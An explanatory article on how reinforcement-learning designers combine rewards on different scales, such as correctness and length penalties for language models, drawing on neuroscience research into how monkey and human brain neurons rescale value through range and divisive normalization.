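# What research on value in the brain suggests about combining unlike reward signals in AI

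## The problem of adding rewards measured on different scales

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a program or a person scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Designers usually want more than one thing from a system, such as answers that are both correct and short. Because the training procedure uses only one number per outcome, they have to combine several rewards into one. Humans and other animals face a comparable problem when they choose between food, drink, safety and money. Neuroscientists have found that much of the brain activity that tracks the value of such goods stays within fixed limits and rescales according to the available options. Machine-learning researchers use similar rescaling rules, mostly for their own practical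 reasons.

### A correct answer minus a penalty for length

In *OrderGrad*, Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems with a reward that combined correctness and length. Each response earned 1 point if its answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong, minus 0.2 × L/3,072, where L is its length in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and 3,072 is the maximum length. At these settings, one correct answer offsets the penalty for 15,360 tokens, five times the maximum length, so every correct response scores higher than every wrong one.

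Suppose a programmer forgets to divide by 3,072 and subtracts 0.2 points per token. The weight is still 0.2 and the designers still want the same things, but a correct answer now offsets the penalty for only five tokens. A correct solution of 400 tokens scores −79, while a wrong guess of 10 tokens scores −2. A model trained on that total will learn to be brief and can ignore the mathematics. The weight is meaningless without the units of both rewards. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) accordingly recommends a small per-token factor to keep length from dominating the total, and *LEAD* (2026) treats the ratio of the two weights as the setting that determines how strongly length influences training.

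In the run by Parmas and colleagues, however, the model performed poorly with the plain sum and its outputs collapsed, even though the units were sensible and the penalty could never cancel the reward for a correct answer. This is partly because training works on differences in reward between responses, and the size of those differences varies from problem to problem. If the model fails a hard problem on every attempt, all its attempts earn the same 0 for correctness, so they differ only in length and training favours the shortest failure. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) show algebraically that a length term added to the reward keeps its influence even where correctness carries almost no information. In their experiments, responses shortened rapidly at every weight they tried, and task performance fell.

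*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes the same pattern, with accuracy dropping abruptly as responses shorten, often early in training. Most of this evidence comes from researchers proposing an alternative to the plain sum, which gave them some reason to show it at its worst. A length penalty can also shorten responses without much loss of accuracy. When Parmas and colleagues penalized only the two longest of every four responses for length, and gave credit for correctness only to the best two, responses became much shorter and the model solved nearly as many problems as before.

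Adding rewards measured on different scales was a problem before language models. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) demonstrates it with a learner that has three possible actions and receives two rewards for each. The first reward had a weight of 0.1 and the second a weight of 0.9, so the second should have had more influence on the learner's choice. Multiplying the first reward by 20 without changing the weights had the same effect as raising its weight to 2, and the learner switched to the action that was best for the first reward.

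One remedy is to bring the rewards to a similar scale before weighting them. *MORAL* (2022) divides each reward by the average total collected by a system already trained on that reward. This removes the units, but it relies on a constant estimated once, and the average total is a poor guide to how much the reward varies between the outcomes being compared.

### Reward, value and the common currency

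A reward is the number a learner receives for an outcome, and training pushes the learner to increase it. A composite reward combines several rewards into one number, usually as a weighted sum. Value is how much an option is worth to the chooser, and it need not be proportional to the quantity on offer. *Efficient coding and the neural representation of value* (Louie and Glimcher, 2012) gives the example of someone who values ten apples less than ten times as much as one. A value signal is neural activity that rises or falls with this worth. (In reinforcement learning, "value" also has a narrower sense, the total future reward that a learner expects.) The difference between a reward and a value signal matters when one field borrows from the other. Designers write the reward, and rescaling it may change what the system learns to do. Researchers have to infer a value signal from recordings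 and choices, and the brain may rescale it at one stage and compensate at another.

The common-currency hypothesis holds that the brain compares unlike goods by putting them on one scale of value. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, adds that the scale must record how much better one option is than another, as well as which is better. Supporters cite brain imaging, recordings from single neurons, and the economy of a shared scale. Without one, a chooser who compares ten kinds of goods needs a separate exchange rate for each of 45 pairs, and has to revise nine of them whenever one good changes in worth. Critics reply that people often choose by shortcuts that involve no overall value, and that preferences shift with context in ways a fixed scale would not allow. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* argues that there may be no common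 currency at all. Kable (2025), in *Neuroeconomics*, reports that opinions vary widely on how much value signals depend on context. Some researchers doubt that the brain maximizes value in any form, while others see the context effects as a predictable result of neural efficiency.

Sripada answers some of the critics by distinguishing the moment of choice from the learning that comes before it. Some learning methods, such as policy gradients, adjust the probability of each action directly without storing a value for it. During learning, they still need a single total reward to determine which actions become more probable. Language models trained on composite rewards commonly learn this way. Such a model doesn't have to weigh correctness against brevity as it writes, because the composite reward set their relative weights during training.

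### Three rescaling formulas

Each of the common rescaling rules adjusts a value based on the values in a comparison set of options, outcomes or samples. The set might be the snacks on a table, the juices a monkey has been offered over the past few minutes, or several responses a model wrote to the same prompt.

Divisive normalization divides a value by a constant plus the sum of the values in the set:

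v ÷ (c + sum)

Louie and Glimcher trace the rule to models of the visual cortex, where it describes how surrounding stimuli dampen a neuron's response. Range normalization expresses a value as its position between the lowest and the highest in the set:

(v − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

Z-score normalization subtracts the mean of the set and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of spread:

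(v − mean) ÷ standard deviation

In one example, three items are worth 2, 4 and 10, and the divisive constant is zero. The values sum to 16 and range from 2 to 10, with a mean of 5.33 and a standard deviation of 3.40. The example then adds a fourth item, also worth 4.

| Value | Divisive, three items | Divisive, four items | Range, three items | Range, four items | Z-score, three items | Z-score, four items |
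|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | −0.98 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.39 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| 4 (added) | | 0.20 | | 0.25 | | −0.33 |

The fourth item raises the sum to 20, so the divisive values of the original three all fall by a fifth. Their range values don't change, because the lowest and highest items are the same. Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, built an experiment on this contrast, since the number of options affects value only under the divisive rule. However, range values do change when a new item falls outside the existing range. If the fourth item were worth 20 instead, the range value of the item worth 10 would drop from 1 to 0.44.

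All three rules solve the problem of units. Multiplying 2, 4 and 10 by 20 leaves every three-item figure in the table unchanged. But the rules differ in how they treat the zero point. Adding 10 to each value leaves the range values and z-scores unchanged but changes the divisive values to 0.26, 0.30 and 0.43. The divisive rule therefore needs a meaningful zero, and it works poorly with penalties because negative numbers can bring the sum close to zero.

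Without the constant in the divisive rule, an option on its own always gets a value of 1, whether it is worth 2 or 10. With a constant of 4, the same two options get 0.33 and 0.71. The other two formulas are undefined when every value in the set is identical, because the range and the standard deviation are then zero. *LEAD* avoids this by adding a tiny number to the standard deviation.

In this literature, a model's name does not reliably indicate its formula. The "range normalization" model in *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative* divides each value by 1 plus a weighted range, without subtracting the lowest value. With a weight of 1, it turns 2, 4 and 10 into 0.22, 0.44 and 1.11.

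A reward can be bounded, adaptively normalized, or both. A bounded reward stays within a fixed limit however good or bad the outcome, as when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Adaptive normalization re-estimates its constants from recent or present data, so the same outcome can earn different amounts at different times. Cutting every reward off at 1 sets a bound but does not adapt. Z-scores adapt but have no fixed ceiling, because the highest possible score in a set of n items is the square root of n − 1, which is 1.41 for three items and almost 10 for a hundred. The length factor that Li and colleagues use is both bounded and adaptive. It equals 1 ÷ (1 + α × length/average length), where α is a positive constant and the average covers the responses to the same prompt. It always lies between 0 and 1, and a 2,000-token response gets a lower factor among short responses than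 among long ones.

### Efficient coding

Neuroscientists have proposed a general explanation for why a brain would rescale value, called the efficient coding hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, neural systems match their responses to the inputs they usually receive, and so convey as much information as their limited capacity allows. The limits are physical. A neuron cannot fire fewer than zero spikes per second, and its maximum is a few hundred, according to *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*. Its firing also varies even when the input is the same. Greater precision also uses more energy, as Glimcher (2022) stresses.

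Suppose a neuron fires between 0 and 100 spikes per second, and its rate varies randomly by about 5. If it uses one spike per second for each unit of value from 0 to 100, options worth 2, 4 and 10 produce rates of 2, 4 and 10, and the random variation hides the difference between the first two. If these are the only options, the neuron leaves nine-tenths of its range unused. Mapping values from 2 to 10 onto the full range gives rates of 0, 25 and 100, which are easy to tell apart. But a rate of 100 then represents only the best option available, which in richer surroundings might be worth 1,000.

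The best-known evidence comes from the senses. Louie and Glimcher describe Laughlin's 1981 work on contrast-sensitive neurons in the fly's eye. The neurons' response curve is steepest at the contrasts most common in natural scenes, so they use all their levels of activity about equally often. Polania et al. (2019) explain that an efficient sensory system is most precise for the conditions that occur most often, and they apply the same principle to subjective value.

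The step from sensory coding to value is less secure than the sensory findings. The value of water depends on the animal's thirst as well as on the outside world, and Louie and Glimcher present efficient coding of value as a hypothesis. *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior* also describes the extension of efficient coding to decision-making as partly unsettled. The principle doesn't determine a single formula, either. Glimcher cites mathematical analyses in which divisive normalization comes close to the greatest possible efficiency per spike. By contrast, a neuron that used all its response levels equally would represent three equally frequent values as 0, 0.5 and 1, whether the values were 2, 4 and 10 or 2, 9 and 10.

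### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Rescaling rewards by a comparison set can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, a principle that standard theories of choice assume. It requires that the preference between two options, A and B, not depend on whether a third option, C, is present. *Choice Set Effects* (Dean, 2022) explains that when an option is added, the chooser should either take it or choose as before. A diner who prefers soup to salad may order fish if it is available, but has no reason to switch to salad. Where choices vary from day to day, the principle applies to proportions. A diner who orders soup twice as often as salad should keep to that ratio on days when fish is available but does not appeal.

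None of the three formulas changes the order of items within a set, so a chooser who always took the highest rescaled value would still obey the principle. Real choosers are inconsistent, and the gap between two rescaled values affects how often they pick the worse item. In the table, adding a second item worth 4 narrows the gap between 10 and the original 4 from 0.375 to 0.30 under the divisive formula. If the noise stays the same, the chooser will pick the worse of the two more often. Under the z-score formula, the gap widens from 1.77 to 2.00, which would have the opposite effect.

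People do break the principle, though rescaling is only one possible reason. Sripada discusses a hiring decision in which opinion is evenly divided between candidate A, who has the better personality, and candidate B, who has the better work ethic. A third candidate who closely resembles A takes votes mainly from A and barely changes B's share, so the ratio of A's votes to B's changes. In the model that Sripada favours, the cause is attention. Thinking about work ethic favours only B, while thinking about personality favours both A and the similar candidate, who split the advantage.

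## Monkeys choosing between juices: neurons that rescale value to the range on offer

To test whether neurons rescale value, researchers first need to measure how much the animal values each option. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad, neurobiologists at Harvard Medical School, did this by having monkeys choose between juices. They also recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. In 2006 they reported that some of these neurons represent the value of different juices in a shared unit.

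### An exchange rate between juices

*Choices, Values and Neurons* (Padoa-Schioppa, 2010) describes the task. A monkey fixed its gaze on a screen, saw two offers, such as one drop of one juice and three drops of another, waited a second or two, and then looked at the offer it wanted. The amounts and positions varied from trial to trial. When the amounts were equal, the monkey usually chose its preferred juice, A, but it switched to juice B if offered enough of it. The researchers plotted how often it chose B at each ratio of the amounts and fitted an S-shaped curve. The exchange rate is the ratio at which the monkey chose each juice half the time. In one session, a drop of water was worth 4.1 drops of low-sugar Kool-Aid. The rate differed between monkeys, pairs of drinks and sessions.

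Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe three groups of neurons. Offer value cells track the value of one particular juice, whether or not the monkey chooses it. Chosen value cells track the value of whichever juice the monkey chooses, and taste cells signal only which juice that was. The activity of all three groups did not depend on which side of the screen a juice appeared on or which way the monkey had to look to get it.

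The chosen value cells offer the most direct test of a shared unit. Suppose a monkey treats three drops of apple juice as equal to one drop of grape juice. A cell that tracks value in that unit should fire at the same rate for six drops of apple as for two of grape, and an article in the Harvard Gazette, *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007), reports that it does. Padoa-Schioppa also calculates an exchange rate from the neurons themselves, by dividing the extra spikes that a cell fires per drop of A by the extra spikes per drop of B. For one cell the result was 3.0, with a margin of 1.4 either way, while the monkey's choices gave 3.2. That margin is wide, so the case for a match rests on the whole population, 817 responses in the comparison that Padoa-Schioppa plots. (A response here is one cell's activity during one part of the trial.)

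### Changing the alternative

In 2008 Padoa-Schioppa and Assad added a third juice. The monkeys chose between A and B, B and C, or A and C, with the pair changing from trial to trial. Across 124 sessions and 557 neurons, a cell's response to juice B did not depend on whether the alternative was A or C, which the researchers call menu invariance. Under divisive normalization, a more valuable alternative would have lowered the response to B.

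Menu invariance means that each juice has the same value whatever the alternative. It matters because it guarantees transitive choices, so a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The exchange rates also have to multiply. If one drop of A is worth two of B, and one of B is worth three of C, then one drop of A must be worth six of C. If a monkey preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and its choices followed values, then the value of at least one juice must have changed with the pair.

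Other experiments suggest that menu invariance has limits, because the alternative affected how neurons responded to an option. Zhang, Xie and Yang (2022), in *Reward salience but not spatial attention dominates the value representation*, showed monkeys two pictures associated with different amounts of juice. Orbitofrontal neurons mostly tracked the more rewarding picture and responded only weakly to the value of the other. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, presented two options in sequence and found that many neurons tracked the difference in value once the second appeared. Both tasks differed from the juice-choice task, however, and in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues the monkeys were detecting a change in brightness rather than choosing between juices.

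### The slope of the response

A neuron can ignore the alternative and still respond differently to the same drop of juice on different occasions. In 2009 Padoa-Schioppa reported that orbitofrontal neurons adjust to the range of values on offer, in a neural version of range normalization. When the smallest offer is zero, the firing rate follows this formula:

rate = baseline + span × (value ÷ range of values)

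A hypothetical neuron has a baseline of 5 and a span of 20 spikes per second. The monkey is offered 0 to 2 drops of a juice in one block of trials and 0 to 10 drops in the next.

| Drops offered | Rate when offers run from 0 to 2 | Rate when offers run from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 15 | 7 |
| 2 | 25 | 9 |
| 5 | | 15 |
| 10 | | 25 |

The slope is 20 ÷ 2 = 10 spikes per second for each drop in the narrow block, and 20 ÷ 10 = 2 in the wide block. One drop is easier to tell from two in the narrow block, but 15 spikes per second means one drop in the narrow block and five in the wide block.

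Padoa-Schioppa compared 937 offer value responses recorded with value ranges of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10. The span of firing rates did not differ detectably between these ranges, as the formula predicts.

Kobayashi, Pinto de Carvalho and Schultz (2010), in *Adaptation of Reward Sensitivity in Orbitofrontal Neurons*, tested the idea with a different design. Two monkeys saw a picture that showed whether the possible amounts of juice were close together or far apart, then a second picture that showed the exact amount. For one monkey, the narrow set was 0.20, 0.34 and 0.48 ml, and the wide set was 0.06, 0.34 and 0.62 ml. Both sets had the same average, so any change in the slope of firing rate against juice amount had to come from the spread. One neuron fired between about 5 and 35 spikes per second in both conditions. When the range doubled, its slope fell by almost exactly half, from 100.0 to 49.3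 spikes per second per millilitre.

Only 38 of the 149 responses that varied with the amount of juice had a significantly steeper slope in the narrow condition, 30 from one monkey and eight from the other. The degree of adaptation varied continuously across the population, so these 38 are the clearest cases and not a separate type of cell. The adapting responses carried about 0.2 bits of information about the amount of juice in both conditions, whereas responses that did not adapt carried less in the narrow condition than in the wide one.

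Kobayashi and colleagues compare the adjustment to a z-score, but their experiment can't distinguish a z-score from range normalization. Each set had three evenly spaced amounts, so doubling the standard deviation also doubled the range.

The effect also appears in human brain imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen (the BOLD signal) that reflect the combined activity of many neurons. In *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation*, Cox and Kable (2014) had people choose between a fixed immediate payment and various later payments, whose subjective values covered a narrow range in one condition and a wide range in the other. Activity tracked value in the ventral striatum, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and two parts of the cingulate cortex, and the results throughout this network were consistent with range adaptation. Because a BOLD signal combines so many neurons,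 it cannot show whether each one adapts a little or a few adapt fully.

### Ignoring the menu, adapting to the block

Menu invariance and range adaptation are compatible because the first concerns the other juice on the screen at the moment of choice, while the second concerns the amounts of a juice that the monkey has been offered over many trials. *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior* makes the same distinction for sensory neurons, between what surrounds a stimulus and what came before it. In the example above, one drop of juice produces 15 spikes per second throughout the narrow block and 7 throughout the wide block, whatever the alternative.

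The speed of adaptation supports this explanation. Kobayashi and colleagues switched between narrow and wide sets at three rates. When the set could change on every trial, 6 of 47 responses adapted (13%). With sets lasting about six trials, 5 of 32 adapted (16%), and with sets lasting about 28 trials, 27 of 70 did (39%). In all three schedules, the first picture on each trial showed the monkey which set applied, so adaptation seems to depend on recent experience as well as on the cue. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai conclude that some adaptation happens from one trial to the next but full adaptation takes at least 10 to 20 trials.

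The design of the 2008 experiment also helps to explain why it found no sign of adaptation. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad had adjusted the maximum amounts so that the three pairs of juices covered similar ranges of value, and that the pair changed on every trial. The neurons therefore had little difference in range to adapt to and little time to adapt.

Range adaptation may also explain an older result. Wolfram Schultz describes a 1999 experiment with Léon Tremblay in which a neuron responded to a piece of apple when the alternative in that block was cereal, which the monkey liked less. When the alternative was a raisin, which the monkey liked more, the neuron responded to the raisin and no longer to the apple. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai read this as range adaptation, although it looks like a code for "the better of the two". If cereal is worth 1, apple 2 and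 raisin 3, the apple is at the top of the range in the first block and at the bottom in the second.

### How the decision circuit avoids a bias

If each group of neurons adapts to the range of its own juice, a circuit that simply compares their firing rates will choose badly. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with offers of 0 to 2 drops of A and 0 to 5 drops of B. One drop of A is half the maximum, so it produces the same firing rate as 2.5 drops of B. If the offers of B run from 0 to 10 drops instead, one drop of A produces the same rate as five drops of B. The monkey's exchange rate between the juices would double even though its tastes had not changed.

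The same arithmetic applies to a composite reward. If a designer divides each reward by its own range and keeps the weights fixed, doubling the range of one reward halves how much each unit of that reward adds to the total.

Rustichini and colleagues tested for this bias in 220 sessions. In each session, they halved or doubled the range of one juice between the first block and the second. Without any correction, the exchange rate in one block should have been twice that in the other, but the ratio of the two rates averaged 1.006. Some later stage of the decision circuit must therefore undo the effect of the rescaling.

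Rustichini and colleagues propose that the correction happens in the connections between the offer value cells and the neurons that compare the juices. Each juice's connections would strengthen in proportion to its range of value. Suppose one drop of A is worth 2.5 drops of B. Offers of 0 to 2 drops of A then cover 5 units of value, and offers of 0 to 10 drops of B cover 10. One drop of A produces half the maximum firing rate, and half of 5 is 2.5. An offer of 2.5 drops of B produces a quarter of the maximum rate, and a quarter of 10 is also 2.5, so the neurons correctly treat the two offers as equal. The researchers inferred this mechanism from the monkeys' choices and left a direct test to later experiments. They also suggest that if the connections adjusted more slowly than the neurons, the result would be temporary biases similar to the framing and anchoring effects that psychologists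 find in people.

If the circuit undoes the rescaling, it is not obvious why the neurons should rescale at all. The reason is noise. In the model that Rustichini and colleagues use, the probability of choosing A rises with this quantity:

(K_A q_A t_A − K_B q_B t_B) ÷ √[χ (K_A² q_A t_A + K_B² q_B t_B)]

Here q is the number of drops, t the slope in spikes per drop, K the strength of the connections, and χ a constant for the random variation that neurons share. Unshared variation would largely average out across many cells. The top of the fraction is the difference between the two signals and the bottom is the noise. Doubling both slopes doubles the difference but multiplies the noise by only 1.41, so the circuit picks the better juice more reliably. The slope can rise only until the largest offer drives the neuron to its maximum rate. The best slope is therefore that maximum rate divided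 by the largest quantity on offer, which is full range adaptation. Correcting the connections afterwards keeps this advantage. When the ranges are unequal, the best setting leaves a small bias towards the juice with the larger value range.

"Optimal" here means that the monkey obtains the most value on average, and the result assumes that firing rises in a straight line with value. Without that assumption, a different response would have been better in these experiments. Suppose A is always one drop, B varies from 0 to 5 drops, and one drop of A is worth two of B. The better choice then depends only on whether there are more than two drops of B, so the best response is a step, with no firing below two drops and maximum firing above. Steps would also have been best in 200 of the 208 sessions, because at least one juice came as a single drop whenever both were on offer. The neurons adjusted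 the slope of their responses, but the responses stayed close to a straight line. They also did not follow the sensory pattern of changing most steeply where inputs are most frequent.

The monkeys lost little from this rigidity. On a scale where 0 means always taking the better offer and 1 means choosing at random, their average loss was 0.05, and some of that may have had other causes. Nobody can switch off adaptation in a living monkey, so Rustichini and colleagues simulated its absence by making the choice curve shallower. The loss rose to 0.15 when the curve was half as steep and to 0.55 when it was a tenth as steep. The true loss is uncertain because we don't know how much shallower the curve would become without adaptation. The theory also predicts that choices should be less consistent when values cover a wider range, and this could be checked directly. In 164 sessions, both monkeys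 showed this pattern, with correlations of −0.41 and −0.26 between the range and the steepness of the curve.

### Partial adaptation

In later recordings, Conen and Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex*, changed the range of juice values between two blocks of trials in each session. Neurons adapted to both the highest and the lowest value in the block, but only partly. Suppose the offers run from 0 to 10 drops in one block and from 5 to 10 in the next. A fully adapted neuron would fire at its lowest rate for an offer of five drops in the second block, while a partly adapted neuron would fire at a higher rate.

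In a simulation, Conen and Padoa-Schioppa found that raising the lowest firing rate made choices less consistent and reduced the value obtained. This fits the noise argument, since a neuron's variability grows with its firing rate and the extra spikes don't help distinguish the offers. The simulation also complicates the earlier prediction about wide ranges. When it included both neurons that fire more as value rises and neurons that fire less, the value obtained was highest for ranges of intermediate width.

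Rescaling can also persist in behaviour. *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys* reports that monkeys partly rescaled the value of juice to the other amounts possible in the block, and that their orbitofrontal neurons did the same. The neurons' responses reflected both the current block and the wider context of past rewards. So a correction that keeps the exchange rate between two juices stable may leave other effects of context in place.

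### The dispute over a common currency

The juice experiments are among the main evidence for a common currency, and other studies extend them to less similar goods. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai cite orbitofrontal neurons that combine the amount of juice with the delay or physical effort needed to get it. They also describe an experiment in which male macaques gave up juice to look at pictures of females, and the neurons tracked value as measured by that trade-off. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reports that in people, overlapping regions respond to the value of money, smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes, and part of one region tracks the exchange rate between money and attractive faces. The signals also change with the animal's needs. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) found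 that as monkeys consumed rewards that satisfied them at different speeds, their choices shifted and the neurons' responses fell accordingly.

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that neural activity correlates with value but doubt that the brain normally computes value in order to choose. They define value strictly, as a quantity that an option has on its own and that does not change with the options it is compared with. Range adaptation counts against such a quantity, because an adapted firing rate does not correspond to a fixed value. Kobayashi and colleagues partly concede this. They say that adapted signals allow consistent comparisons within the current range but do not put value on a common scale across an unlimited range, and they suggest that neurons that do not adapt could provide more stable values over wider ranges.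 The stable exchange rates in the 220 sessions are another reply, since the monkeys chose as if a common scale were available after the correction. But this is evidence from behaviour, and Hayden and Niv mainly object to inferring a quantity in the brain from behaviour that fits it. They borrow the economist Milton Friedman's example of a billiards player who makes shots as if by expert geometry without knowing any.

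A second difficulty is that value correlates with attention, planned actions and vigour, so a neuron that tracks one of these may appear to track value. In the experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues, monkeys moved their eyes faster and made fewer errors when they expected more juice. These effects were also steeper in the narrow condition, where reaction time changed by 56.6 milliseconds per millilitre, compared with 29.0 in the wide one. A neuron that tracked motivation would therefore have adapted in the same way. This objection is weaker for the choice task, because offer value cells track the value of one juice even when the monkey chooses the other. Zhang and colleagues provide evidence against attention to a location as the explanation. Their monkeys attended to the picture that a cue pointed to, but the neurons tracked the more rewarding picture.

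Hayden and Niv suggest as an alternative that animals learn directly what to do in each situation. They also point to shortcuts, such as comparing options on one feature and moving to the next only if the first does not decide the choice. This kind of shortcut fits the juice choices poorly. A monkey that compared flavour first would always take its favourite, and one that compared amount first would always take the larger offer, but real monkeys trade flavour against amount. Direct learning is harder to exclude, because monkeys in recording experiments have usually had long training and see the same offers many times.

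Preferences also depend on how researchers test them. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* reports that when two juices were offered one after the other instead of together, monkeys chose less accurately and favoured both the second offer and their preferred juice. An exchange rate measured in one version of the task would not have predicted choices in the other. This could mean that the brain has no single stored value for each juice, or that it compares values less well when it has to remember one of them.

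*Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* notes that single orbitofrontal neurons often do not encode value independently of other things. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai discuss a study in which monkeys played rock-paper-scissors against a computer, and some neurons signalled the location chosen and the juice that another choice would have earned. In a related case, neurons signalled which of two targets a monkey had selected. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai reply that only location distinguished the targets, so the neurons may have encoded the option's identity. This is possible, but if location can count as identity whenever it matters to the task, few results could contradict the theory.

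Mixed signals in single neurons do not rule out a common currency, because the brain may read value from many neurons together. If one neuron's firing rate tracks value plus a choice signal, and another's tracks value minus the same signal, adding the two rates leaves only value. In *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* (2020), Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues analysed monkeys' orbitofrontal activity in this way and found separate dimensions for value and choice. Researchers can therefore extract value from the population, but this doesn't prove that the rest of the brain does.

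Interfering with the orbitofrontal cortex gives more direct evidence of its role, but the results conflict. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that electrical stimulation can bias choices, that lesions and inactivation have had inconsistent effects, and that other regions also carry value signals. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak stimulation disrupted the comparison of two juices without changing the value of either offer. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai cite patients with orbitofrontal damage who made intransitive choices between foods more often than healthy people did. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020) reports that after part of the orbitofrontal cortex was switched off, exchange rates between juices changed erratically and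 choices became less consistent. Losing a common scale could have these effects, but so could losing a learned set of responses to particular offers.

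## A third option changes the choice: value divided by the sum of the alternatives

The orbitofrontal neurons that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded responded to a juice in the same way whatever the alternative, but the alternatives do affect neurons in the lateral intraparietal cortex, a region that helps to direct eye movements. Each of these neurons has a response field, the part of the visual scene in which a target makes it fire, and it fires faster when looking at that target earns a larger reward. Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011), in *Reward-value based gain control*, found that when targets outside the response field gained value, the neuron fired less for its own target, even though that target's value had not changed.

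Surrounding stimuli dampen the responses of visual neurons in a similar way. Louie and colleagues saw the other targets affect both baseline firing and the response to the targets, and they report that divisive normalization describes this effect precisely. Rorie, Gao and colleagues also found that activity in this region reflects the value of a target outside the response field (*Integration of Sensory and Reward Information during Perceptual Decision-Making*).

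A more valuable target elsewhere also makes the monkey less likely to look at the neuron's own target, so the neuron might track the planned eye movement instead of value. *Efficiently irrational* (Glimcher, 2022) addresses this objection with recordings from 2004, in which parietal firing rates closely followed an option's value but not the probability that the animal would choose it.

*Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior* models how a circuit could perform the division. One group of neurons carries the values of the options. A second group adds up the first group's activity and inhibits it, until each option's firing rate settles at its value divided by 1 plus the total inhibition. A more valuable alternative raises the inhibition on every option, including itself. Nobody has yet identified the circuit that does this in the brain.

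### Free choices and forced ones

Neurons in the medial orbitofrontal cortex respond differently from those in the part of the orbitofrontal cortex where Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded. In *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex*, Yamada, Louie and colleagues (2018) offered two monkeys a choice between a certain amount of water and a 50% chance of a different amount. Pie charts showed the amounts. When the offers appeared, 28 of the 101 neurons tracked relative value, meaning their firing rose with the expected value of one option and fell with that of the other.

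The researchers fitted several formulas to these signals. The divisive one was:

rate = maximum × (β + own value) ÷ (σ + own value + other value)

Here β sets the baseline activity and σ sets how sensitive the neuron is to value. Typical fitted figures were a maximum of about 20 spikes per second, a β of 80 microlitres of water and a σ of 90. With these figures, the neuron fires 14.8 times per second for an option worth 120 microlitres when the alternative is worth 60, and 10.3 times when it is worth 180.

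The divisive formula fitted better than a plain fraction without β and σ, a subtraction of one value from the other, and a range rule. It still fitted best after a penalty for its extra constant, and it best predicted data that the researchers had held back from the fitting. It explained 40% of the variation in the neurons' average responses to the 20 pairs of offers. Single trials are much noisier, and for one example neuron the formula explained 46% of the variation in the averages but 13.5% of the variation from trial to trial. Yamada and colleagues compared the formulas only on signals that already rose with one option and fell with the other, about 27% of those they examined, so the result applies only to relative signals and doesn't explain the other neurons.

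On other trials, a coloured marker showed the monkey that only one of the two options would be rewarded. Both pie charts stayed on the screen, but the divisive model fitted these trials poorly. Yamada and colleagues suggest that these neurons normalize value when the animal has a meaningful alternative. But in each block, the 36 forced trials always came before the 50 free ones, so the monkeys also had less experience of the current offers when they made forced choices.

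Bavard and colleagues describe the evidence for divisive normalization in the brain's main valuation areas as scant, and cite this experiment as an exception. They think it more plausible in regions that serve perception and attention, such as the parietal cortex. *The Normalization of Consumer Valuations*, by Webb, Glimcher and Louie, uses a model consistent with this, in which some regions first work out what each option is worth regardless of the action needed to get it, and others then rescale those values to make a choice. On that view, the stable juice values in one area and the relative values in another belong to different stages of one decision.

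### From a smaller gap to more errors

If the second stage divides by a sum, a third option should affect the choice between the best two even when nobody picks it. In a simple version of the model that Webb and colleagues use, an option's rescaled value is:

value ÷ (σ + ω × sum of all values)

The weight ω sets how strongly the options suppress each other, and at zero there is no normalization. All options share the same denominator, so the gap between the best two is:

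(best − second best) ÷ (σ + ω × sum of all values)

In a comparison of the best two options, the third option's value appears only in the denominator. As that value rises, the denominator grows and the gap between the best two shrinks. The firing that represents each option also varies randomly, and if that variation stays the same size, it will put the second-best option ahead more often.

Suppose a shopper values two snacks at $4 and $3. With σ at $1 and ω at 1, we multiply the results by 100 to get spikes per second. Each signal varies randomly and independently around its average with a standard deviation of 10 spikes per second, so the difference between two signals has a standard deviation of 14.1. The last column of the table gives the share of direct comparisons in which the $3 snack's signal would be higher than the $4 snack's.

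| Value of third snack | Rate for the $4 snack | Rate for the $3 snack | Gap | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50.0 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 19% |
| $1 | 44.4 | 33.3 | 11.1 | 22% |
| $2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 24% |

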